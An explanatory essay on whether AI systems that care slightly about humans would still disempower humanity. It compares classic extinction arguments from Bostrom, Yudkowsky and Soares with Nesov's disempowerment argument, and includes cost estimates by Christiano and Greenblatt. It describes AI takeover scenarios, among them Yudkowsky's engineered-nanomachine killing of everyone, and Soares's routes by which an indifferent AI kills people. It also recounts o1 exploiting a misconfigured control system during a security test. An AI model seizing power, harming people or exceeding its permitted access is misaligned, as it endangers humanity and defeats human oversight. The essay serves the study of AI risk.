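# Would AI systems that care slightly about humans still disempower humanity?

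## How does disempowerment differ from the extinction that the classic arguments predict?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. For about two decades, philosophers and AI researchers who worry about this risk have described it mainly as a risk of extinction. They argue that an AI far more capable than any person, with no regard for people, would kill everyone while pursuing an unrelated goal. In a newer argument, the AI cares about people, but only very slightly. Humanity would then probably survive, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems would permanently keep nearly all the resources within reach and make nearly all the decisions.

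AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can keep advancing technology without needing human input. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Misaligned AI has goals that conflict seriously with what its developers intended. A takeover occurs when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, by force or other illegitimate means. This definition doesn't specify what happens to people afterwards, which is what the two arguments mostly disagree about.

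The resources at stake are much larger than the Earth. They are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, which writers on the subject call the cosmic endowment. The endowment is finite because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of range. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025), a plain statement of the newer argument, puts the endowment at about four billion galaxies, a figure from a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg. It shrinks slowly, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that about one part in five billion is lost each year.

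On that scale, even a very weak motive can give humans a lot of resources. Minimal concern is a motive just strong enough for an AI to spend about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources on human welfare. A billionth of four billion galaxies is four galaxies, and a trillionth is 1/250 of a galaxy, which is still vastly more than the Earth.

### Four outcomes

Extinction is the death of every human, with no consensual continuation in another form. The second condition allows for uploading, in which a person's brain is scanned and their mind then runs as software. If everyone freely chose to be uploaded, biological humans would disappear, but humanity would not have gone extinct.

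Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but can never gain more than a tiny share of resources or of control over its future. It need not involve hardship. Nesov expects AI systems that keep humans at all to do it well, since providing superior technology and good administration would take little beyond the matter they have already set aside. But that matter can support only so much computation, so nobody inside the human allotment could grow into a mind equal to the AI systems in charge. In the very distant future, when usable energy runs short everywhere, a small allotment would force people to shrink their civilisation or end it.

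The definition requires disempowerment to be permanent. In *Existential Risks* (2002), which gave the field its central term, Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. By the same standard, a century of AI rule that people later overthrew would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

Humanity might also survive with a large share of the future, either because developers give AI the goals they intended or because AI systems decide to share. One reader who replied to Nesov thought disempowerment was unstable, because AI systems that valued people slightly less would let them die out, while systems that valued them slightly more would give human preferences real weight. Whether the range between those outcomes is narrow depends on the scale. A tenth and a billionth are both small fractions, but a tenth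 is a hundred million times larger, so an AI's concern for humans could vary enormously within that range without leading to either outcome.

Some futures would be worse than death. The reviewer of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines centuries of misery for everyone, followed immediately by extinction, and notes that people locked into such a state would have been denied the escape of an earlier extinction. The reviewer also thinks that permanent dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other existential risks. An AI that was merely indifferent to humans would be unlikely to cause such a future. Nesov observes that factory-farmed animals suffer because they are useful to farmers, whereas a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to run any process that hurts them as a by-product. An outcome worse than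 death would more plausibly come from an AI that had some use for humans or disliked them.

The line between these outcomes is less clear than the definitions suggest. In a reply under the essay, Nesov considers an especially stingy superintelligence that does not scan anyone. It lets the living die and restarts humanity later, when convenient, from genetic data and internet archives. AI systems play the parts of humans in the first generation's society. Nesov counts this as preserving "the future of humanity", which the essay defines as all the later minds and developments that grow out of present civilisation. For everyone now alive, however, it is extinction, because they all die without having consented.

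### Why "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and disempowerment

The standard definitions of existential risk and existential catastrophe do not distinguish extinction from survival without power. Bostrom's 2002 definition covered any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2012 revision, quoted alongside the original in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, refers to premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

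If a disaster is measured by how much of its possible future humanity loses, disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction. If AI systems left humanity a billionth of the resources it could otherwise have used in space, humanity would lose 99.9999999 per cent of what it might have had, compared with 100 per cent in extinction. A philosopher who cares chiefly about the long run can treat that difference as negligible, but the eight billion people alive today would die in an extinction and could live through disempowerment.

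Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. A comfortable but powerless humanity fits none of these well. Its people are alive, its civilisation has not collapsed, and Ord describes the dystopian case as a world locked into a terrible form "with little or no value", which is a harsh description of a humanity living well in four galaxies. Such a future still meets his general definition of existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost nearly all its potential.

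It is also unclear whose potential must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a superintelligence built on Earth. Ord's refers to "humanity", but *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him as saying that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. If the AI systems holding the endowment turned out to be moral agents with excellent lives, humans could lose almost everything and the outcome might still not be a catastrophe under Ord's definition. Bostrom's word "desirable" allows the same result, because whether a catastrophe has occurred then depends on what the AI systems do with the galaxies.

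In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys a related choice between defining the catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value. The choice affects how bad disempowerment looks. Someone who doubts that humans would have used the endowment well can accept that disempowerment destroys nearly all of humanity's potential and still think the expected loss is modest.

### The classic argument for extinction

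The case for extinction grew up over several years in papers, book chapters and online essays. Its steps are these:

1. Goals are independent of intelligence. Nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a machine does not become kind by becoming clever.
2. Most goals reward gathering resources. Whatever a superintelligence ultimately wants, more matter and energy and fewer threats will usually help it.
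3. A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival, human or AI, can resist it.
4. The superintelligence does not care about humans. Their survival has no place among its final goals.
5. It therefore takes the matter and energy on which humans depend, and removes humans themselves if they could get in its way. Everyone dies.

The classic arguments make a case for takeover by claiming that an AI would have alien goals, a reason to gather all the resources it can, and a decisive advantage that lets it do so. To get from takeover to extinction, they also assume that the AI doesn't care about humans at all. If it gives human survival exactly zero weight, any gain from using people's land, sunlight or bodies, however small, is enough reason to kill them. If it gives survival even slightly more weight than that, the size of the gain matters, and the argument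 for extinction needs an estimate of how much the AI would give up by sparing humans.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the first two premises in their best-known form. He calls the independence of goals from intelligence the orthogonality thesis, picturing a graph with intelligence and final goals as its axes and a possible agent at more or less every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a system with very low intelligence might lack the memory to hold very complex goals, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

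Bostrom rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and act on it. He first draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But his thesis does not depend on Hume's view. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would feel bound by them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else that grasp requires. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

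The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which AI systems are possible. Bostrom says in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. If so, an AI that cares slightly about humans is just as possible as one that does not care at all. Bostrom also judges that a system with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but this is a claim about engineering and needs separate support.

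Bostrom's second premise, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain intermediate aims are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

- staying in existence,
- keeping one's present goals,
- becoming more intelligent,
- developing better technology,
- acquiring resources.

The argument for extinction rests mainly on the last of these. Bostrom argues that even an AI with modest wants would have reason to expand, because expansion takes very few resources once technology matures. The AI would only need to build and launch a single self-reproducing space probe to start the gradual colonisation of a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for the planet and computers for working out how to use it better.

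He extends the point to an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value for it. That condition is important for the newer argument, because if the AI had even a slight preference for leaving people alone, that preference would soon outweigh the benefit of another check. An AI that values each additional galaxy as much as the last is a harder case, because the benefit of acquiring more does not shrink.

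Bostrom is more guarded about decisive advantage. He says the first superintelligence could obtain one, and he reasons mostly about a singleton, his term for an agent that has no significant rivals and can set policy for the whole world. He writes that if an AI suspects other superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acting in ways nobody yet fully understands. He therefore concludes only that an AI seeking digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, and will turn on them when it expects to calculate more by destroying them.

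### How the argument developed from 2008 to 2025

The classic argument's claim about power comes from a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer and researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that once an AI has "rapid infrastructure", such as molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), events move at the AI's speed and people can no longer intervene. The AI could then rearrange the solar system unopposed, which would be fatal unless it specifically considered the effects on living things when choosing its actions. The argument's slogan also comes from this chapter, which says that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

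Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence as known and refers readers who doubt them to other introductions. A later edition, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, restores these basics and adds a third source of danger, "alignment difficulty". Yudkowsky means by this that deep technical obstacles stand in the way of aiming a smarter-than-human AI at the right goals, and that developers are not on course to overcome them in time. The addition matters because orthogonality, the independence of goals and intelligence, shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. On this account, one is likely because nobody knows how to build any other kind.

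The list also contains a concrete scenario in which everyone dies. A sufficiently powerful AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds better ones, and these release microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill them all at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He notes that sceptics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 did much of it. That answers their objection, but predicting a protein's shape falls far short of designing a working factory out of proteins, and the scenario remains a thought experiment. Unlike in the story where an AI uses people's atoms for something else, people here die as part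 of the takeover, before the AI would have to decide what to do with any survivors.

Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that performed some powerful and useful task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". The line is partly rhetorical, but it also expresses the view that getting an AI to leave anyone alive is almost the whole problem, and that everything beyond that is a comparatively small step. Anyone who thinks AI systems could come to care slightly about humans by accident, while their developers fail at nearly everything else, has to reject this view.

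Yudkowsky argues that rivalry among AI systems would not protect humanity, so his argument applies to many superintelligences as well as to one. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because they could examine each other's code and make commitments that the others could verify, while humans could neither check those commitments nor make comparable ones.

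*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, brought the argument to a general audience. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, summarises the book's central claim as being that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the possibility of survival in an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* They call death overwhelmingly more likely, and expect an AI to consume the Earth for resources to pursue its goals. But they don't mean the book's title to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave him paralysed from the neck down. Disempowerment roughly corresponds to the paralysis in this analogy. They think it is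 improbable, and bad enough that the chance of it is no reason to build the AI.

### Soares's three routes to death

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) is the most careful short statement of why an indifferent AI would kill people. He responds to the common doubt that an AI with no interest in people might go elsewhere and leave them alone, and describes three ways it would kill them.

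On one route to extinction, the AI uses humans and the rest of the biosphere as material. Living things contain energy, and Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he has not checked the figure for years. He argues that even an AI about to colonise galaxies would have reason to take this small, one-time gain, because an indifferent AI can harvest both the biosphere and richer sources. The biosphere only has to contain more energy than it takes to extract, and any head start might let the AI's probes catch galaxies that would otherwise slip out of reach.

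The AI could also kill everyone by cutting off the Earth's sunlight. If it took the sun apart, or surrounded it with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere) without leaving a gap for the Earth, the Earth would freeze. This route doesn't depend on how much human bodies are worth to the AI.

The remaining route to extinction is deliberate killing. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real threat to the first. Soares thinks that taking humans apart would be easier than watching them so closely that they could never try again. A commenter on the post disputed how much that matters, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. Both can be right, because even if guarding people may take very few resources, an AI that gives their lives no weight would still prefer to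 kill them if that took fewer.

Soares also considers comparisons with cows and horses. He attributes the survival of cows to humans' lack of skill, since nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and those that remain are alive because some people like having them around. He accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would not kill them, provided it enjoyed this more than having whatever it could make out of their bodies. That condition is hard to meet, because a superintelligence could presumably make something that satisfied a vague fondness for people better than actual people do.

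Soares says at the top of his post that it explains why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy life on Earth. The post does not argue that AI will be indifferent, and he added wording to clarify this after readers took him to be claiming more. In the comments he acknowledges again that the point cannot by itself show that everyone will probably die. That conclusion also needs a separate argument that AI is unlikely to care about humans at all. Towards that argument, the post offers only Soares's view that making an AI care even a tiny bit, once it is very capable and has reflected on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", and a suggestion that readers look up the orthogonality thesis and "the fragility of value". The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it cannot show that AI is unlikely to care.

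Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pressed this point in the comments. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, rather than 99 per cent. He argued that sparing people would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for or against their survival would outweigh any incidental gain from killing them. The real dispute, he thought, is therefore whether AI systems would have such a preference. Soares replied that he was not claiming high confidence that humanity would miss out on some small future, on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had not thought much about it because he considered it much less important than securing the cosmic endowment.

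Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with distant galaxies. The commenter compared telling people they will die, when one means that humanity will lose the galaxies, to a climate campaigner claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill the whole human race. Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system at a low level of technology. But he did mean death, and he thought the confined future was unlikely. He also doubted that people would still rank their own lives above humanity's future if they reflected on it. The objection still applies to someone who shares Soares's estimate of how much of the future is at risk but rejects his estimate of how many people will die. That person should give the public a different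 warning from the one in the book's title.

### The two arguments compared

The argument for disempowerment keeps most of the premises of the classic arguments. Nesov accepts that superintelligent AI systems will have an overwhelming advantage over people, and that matter is finite, so anything humans keep is unavailable to the AI systems. The argument differs in its fourth premise, that training on human writing, or partly successful efforts to instil good values, might leave AI systems caring about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would probably not let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. Similar regard from AI systems would keep humans alive, but would give the systems little reason to let humans have a large share of the galaxies. Nesov says the conclusion fails without this premise.

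Nesov's version also doesn't require a coup. AI systems might win a conflict with humans, humans might give up control voluntarily, or humans might gradually lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. The outcome would be much the same. But the AI systems must be coordinated enough to prevent value drift, an unintended change of goals over time or between an AI and its successors. Otherwise, their small regard for humans could disappear. Large numbers of people might still die early on, before the AI systems are so far ahead that sparing everyone is easy.

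| | Classic argument for extinction | Argument for permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for humans | None | Minimal: enough to spend a tiny share of resources on human welfare |
| Control | A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage and takes over | AI systems gain an overwhelming advantage, by takeover or because humans give up control |
| Competition | One AI has no rivals, or several strike bargains that leave humans out | AI systems coordinate well enough to keep their small concern for humans from drifting away |
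| Who dies | Everyone | Possibly no one, though many could die in the transition |
| What is lost | Every human life and the whole cosmic endowment | Nearly all of the cosmic endowment, and control over humanity's future |

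## How much concern would it take to keep humans alive?

Whether minimal concern would be enough to keep people alive depends on what an AI would lose by sparing them, which is mainly time. AI systems that had taken over could build industry extremely fast, and this expansion could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans or stripping the biosphere for energy and materials. To keep people alive, they would have to slow the expansion or pause it long enough to move everyone somewhere safe.

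### Estimates of the cost

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. He thought keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year", and that avoiding this delay would account for most of the gain. He suspected that MIRI's picture of AI progress implied a delay of only hours or days, but he found that picture implausible. Other gains looked smaller to him, and he called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from them.

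A trillionth of the world's present output is about $100 a year for all of humanity, and a billionth is about $100,000. Christiano argued that human societies would spend far more than $100 a year on goals such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods whom hardly anyone believes in. An AI with preferences as messy as people's could easily spend a trillionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, but whether AI systems would have such preferences is a separate question.

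The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He estimates that it would take well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems will eventually reach.

Greenblatt compares three ways of keeping people alive. The most demanding is to preserve the Earth, which would mean doing more of the early building in space. He expects this to take less than three years, and probably less than one. Saving the people but not the planet would require less. The AI systems could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, pause if necessary while they moved everyone inside, and then continue wrecking the surface. Keeping people only as uploads might require less still, perhaps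 a trillionth of resources or less.

These options would preserve very different things. People in shelters would survive the destruction of nearly everything else alive on Earth. One commenter pointed out that an AI that also cared about whales and chimpanzees would have to give up much more, because saving them would mean untangling whole ecosystems. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection. He also counts it as a death if the AI stores the upload and never runs it, though he expects an AI with any motive to run uploads to do so, since running some of them would take almost no resources. For people who regard uploading as death, the option that takes the fewest resources would not count as survival.

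### What a month's delay would cost

The cost of a delay depends on how many galaxies are within reach and how quickly they move out of range. Take the figure of four billion galaxies from *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, and suppose that the expansion of the universe carries one of them out of reach every three years. A year's delay then loses a third of a galaxy:

(1/3) ÷ 4,000,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹¹

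This is about 8 parts in 100 billion. A month's delay costs a twelfth as much, or about 7 parts in a trillion.

Physics gives a somewhat higher rate of loss. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the size of the "affectable universe", the region that a signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year every year, on a scale that factors out the expansion of space. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about three times the share of the radius lost, or roughly one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion, the same figure he gave in *The Precipice*. This rate is about 2.4 times the one in the example above.

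Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in this region, five times as many as Nesov, but the difference hardly affects the result. Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies but also lose fewer each year. Ord finds that the proportion lost to a given delay is almost the same for any top speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light.

The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* independently estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which agrees fairly well with Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³ for the affectable universe. The calculations assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. Ord warns that the limits would need to be reanalysed if cosmologists replaced the standard model with one in which it did not.

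The table gives the cost of several delays in parts per trillion. On this scale, minimal concern covers costs from 1 to 1,000.

| Delay | Cost if one of 4 billion galaxies is lost every three years | Cost at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One month | 7 | 17 |
| One year | 83 | 200 |
| Three years | 250 | 600 |

The loss from a month's delay is well within Christiano's range at either rate. The delay would have to last five years at Ord's rate, or twelve years at the slower one, before a billionth of the reachable resources was lost. The estimates of how long the delay would be are much less certain than the cosmology, and the people who made them say they are guesses. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and Christiano says that the answer depends heavily on how quickly AI develops. Still, if the delay were ten times longer than the month they have in mind,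 the loss would be less than a billionth.

Greenblatt's lowest figure, a trillionth for uploading everyone, is harder to defend. It assumes that scanning eight billion people would delay the expansion by no more than two to four days. When a commenter questioned the gap between the figures for uploading and physical survival, Greenblatt replied that rounding people up and scanning them would probably cause about as much delay as rounding them up and sheltering them. If so, the figure for uploading should be closer to ten trillionths than one.

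After the initial delay, looking after people would take almost no resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humanity a whole star for the long term would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all resources, which fits Ord's count of at least 10²¹ stars. Losing a month at the start would mean giving up as many resources as billions of stars provide. An AI would therefore make nearly all of the sacrifice soon after taking power, and a concern for humans that developed only later would come too late to save anyone.

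### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

An AI needs a reason to make even a very small sacrifice. Yudkowsky (2024) made this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replying to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some of them had argued that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources.

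The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output, or just under half a billionth. An AI that built a Dyson sphere around the sun could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose only that share of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which is the same proportion. Arnault does not hand over the money merely because he can afford it.

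Yudkowsky also considers whether humans could buy the sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. The more productive country can make its own in 26 hours and the less productive one in 50, but if they specialise and trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But this assumes that both countries will continue to exist. A stronger party can also take the weaker one's land, and gains by doing so if the land is worth more than anything the weaker party can offer in trade. To pay for its sunlight, humanity would have to use that light to produce something a superintelligence valued more than what the superintelligence could make with it.

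The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence will want all the sunlight, instead of stopping after a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects this because companies profit from AI that works tenaciously on hard problems. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer security exercise. The software it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that was not lazy, if that was the easiest way to get what it wanted. The o1 case shows persistence on a task its developers had set, which falls short of wanting all the available energy. But a single AI that did want it all would be enough to put the sunlight at risk, even if most others did not.

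The comparison with Arnault is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system will protect people from an indifferent AI, but it is a weak answer to the argument for disempowerment, which assumes that the AI is not indifferent. Yudkowsky says explicitly that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on something he wanted, and that his wanting it would explain the purchase almost entirely. He also gives a figure suggesting that survival would take less energy than his example implies. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could be powered by 800 gigawatts, about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive would not need the resources of a large solar system to do so.

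A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* nevertheless used the sunlight argument against Nesov. The commenter added that billionaires do sometimes give the public things that nobody else would pay for, as Jeff Bezos did when he paid to raise Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor, but the public does not get to choose what they are. Nesov replied that billionaires turn down most requests partly because there are so many similar ones that nobody could afford to meet them all. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that Arnault would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion things. If humanity were one arbitrary item among trillions that AI systems could choose to help, it would have little chance of being chosen. Nesov thinks it would stand out, because there is only one humanity and AI systems would know it as the civilisation they came from.

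### Fixed fractions and weak preferences

Another objection is that an AI might care slightly about humans without spending even a small share of its resources on them. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly with spending slightly. Suppose that preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion. That galaxy still contains a hundred billion stars, and the AI could do a great deal with them. In the reader's analogy, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of their fruit budget on apples, unless they get tired of peaches or want variety. Similarly, an AI could prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still never choose humans over another galaxy.

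Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant that an AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive, however large its total. He did not mean an AI that likes humans a little but likes every alternative more. The reader's AI has what he would call a slight preference, which the size of the universe can outweigh.

Let *c* be the fraction of its resources that an AI loses by sparing humans, and *N* the number of galaxies it can reach. An AI willing to give up a fixed fraction *f* of its resources will spare humans whenever *f* is greater than *c*. An AI with a weak preference instead values human survival at a fixed number of galaxies, *H*, and will spare humans only when *H* is greater than *c* × *N*. If *N* is four billion and sparing humans delays the AI by a month, *c* × *N* is about 1/36 of a galaxy, or nearly three billion stars. The first AI will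 then spare humans if *f* is 7 parts in a trillion, while the second must value human survival more than whatever else it could get from those stars. If the AIs could reach a thousand times as many galaxies, the first would behave the same, but the second would need to value humanity a thousand times more to spare humans.

Another commenter reached a similarly discouraging result by counting computations. Suppose a person needs 100 times their body weight in matter, or about eight tonnes, to live in minimal comfort. By the commenter's rough estimate, an advanced civilisation could use that matter to do more computing in one second than all of today's computers would do in about three billion years. The commenter concluded that no misaligned AI would keep biological humans. But eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is only about one part in 100 billion of the Earth's mass. The calculation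 doesn't show whether an AI would judge the allotment by the huge amount of computing it gave up or by the tiny fraction of matter it set aside.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans, since they are just one use of matter among many, and probably not the best one. But he thinks it is fairly natural to treat beings who already exist differently from raw material. Even people with broadly utilitarian views, he says, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out an alien species for its planet when they would give up so little by leaving it alone.

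His critic agreed that people and committees often behave this way, but thought it poorly described AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever behaviour earned them. The critic also doubted that a slight preference would survive a long plan. An AI that chooses with some randomness might occasionally preserve the Earth if that took a single step, but if it took many steps, the AI would have many chances to switch to something it prefers. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of sticking to the plan at each of a hundred steps would finish it only about once in 38,000 attempts. Another commenter argued that a superintelligence would be particularly unlikely to ignore the absolute size of what it was giving up, because the same blind spot would damage its judgement about everything else.

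Contrary to that last objection, fixed-fraction concern need not be a mistake about size. Someone who refuses to kill a stranger for a fortune can understand how large the fortune is. But the critics are right that the small amount of resources needed to keep humans alive doesn't show which kind of concern an AI would have. The argument for disempowerment requires either fixed-fraction concern or a preference strong enough to outweigh billions of stars.

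### What a small concern would not prevent

Even an AI with a fixed-fraction concern might kill a great many people while taking power. The estimates of delay don't apply here, because sparing people could reduce the AI's chance of getting any of the cosmic endowment. An AI that would give up a billionth of the endowment to save humanity should also accept a reduction of about a billionth in its chance of winning. If killing most people raised that chance by one percentage point, the gain would be ten million times the reduction it would accept. Christiano thinks weaker AI systems are more dangerous in this respect, since they might carry out threats to make people back down, or be unable to make sure that humans were harmless without killing them. Races between AI systems could also make sparing people a greater disadvantage, because a lead of a few days might decide who gets most of the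 resources.

Mass killing might also make a takeover harder. Greenblatt points out that it could provoke a stronger response and lose an AI its human allies, and that coup leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Commenters objected that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not need one. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need few citizens. Another commenter replied that such rulers still need foreign buyers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI that no longer needed to trade with anyone would not face that risk. How much killing would help therefore depends on how strong the AI already is. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast of AI development, the AI systems kill most people only at the end, when, on Greenblatt's reading, doing so barely affects their prospects. He also asks whether killing 90 per cent of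 people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30 per cent. If not, a small concern for humans could save many lives, but it could do little if each additional death made the AI noticeably safer.

The concern might also be for the wrong thing. Humans are prominent in AI training data, so an AI could end up with strong preferences about people that have little to do with their welfare. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them highly approving of it. He counts such a change as a death if it happens without informed consent and turns the person into someone very different. The reader with the peaches noted that if tiny motives can determine what happens to the Earth, harmful ones can too. An AI might want to make the planet more beautiful or more law-abiding, and remove its inhabitants in the process. Greenblatt replied that keeping people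 alive elsewhere would still take few resources. That reply works only if the AI's plans concern the planet and not the people. He considers an active wish to kill humans unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the people alive now.

The estimates count only the galaxies an AI would lose by waiting a month, so they would be far too low if the AI were impatient. If it values everything 5 per cent less for each year of delay, waiting a month loses it about 0.4 per cent of what it wants, roughly 600 million times the loss in galaxies. Much weaker impatience would still outweigh minimal concern. If an AI were willing to give up a billionth of what it wants to keep humans alive, it would refuse a month's delay at any discount rate above about a millionth of one per cent a year. An AI that especially wanted resources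 near the Earth would also give up more by sparing humans, since distant galaxies could not replace those resources. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would make takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a long struggle and more reason to accept a deal that humans offer now. But this would not protect people if an impatient AI took over anyway.

An AI that wanted to keep humans alive might also simply neglect to do so. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing goals that are extremely minor, require very few resources and are unrelated to their other work. For a company with a budget of $100 billion, a trillionth of its spending is ten cents, and a manager's time to decide how to use it would cost far more. An AI might have a huge number of other priorities just as small, and to keep humans alive it would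 have to act on this one early, during the fastest industrial growth in history. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems running such an expansion could be better than human organisations at attending to minor goals. He considers it plausible but unlikely that they would want to keep people alive, understand that they wanted to, and never get around to it.

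## Would advanced AI systems have that much concern?

Sparing humanity might take only a few trillionths of an AI's resources, but the AI would still need a reason to give them up. In 2023, in the comments on another of Soares's essays, he and Christiano debated whether it would have one. At first they disagreed sharply about whether AI systems would care about people at all, but by the end they were mostly arguing about what caring means and whether people would like the results.

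### Why Christiano expects some kindness

Christiano defines kindness as caring whether weak agents that already exist get what they want. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping them. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense cares about what happens to the actual cows, while someone who merely enjoys the sight of cows might prefer a well-designed imitation. The definition avoids Soares's objection that a superintelligence with a vague fondness for people could satisfy that fondness better with something other than people.

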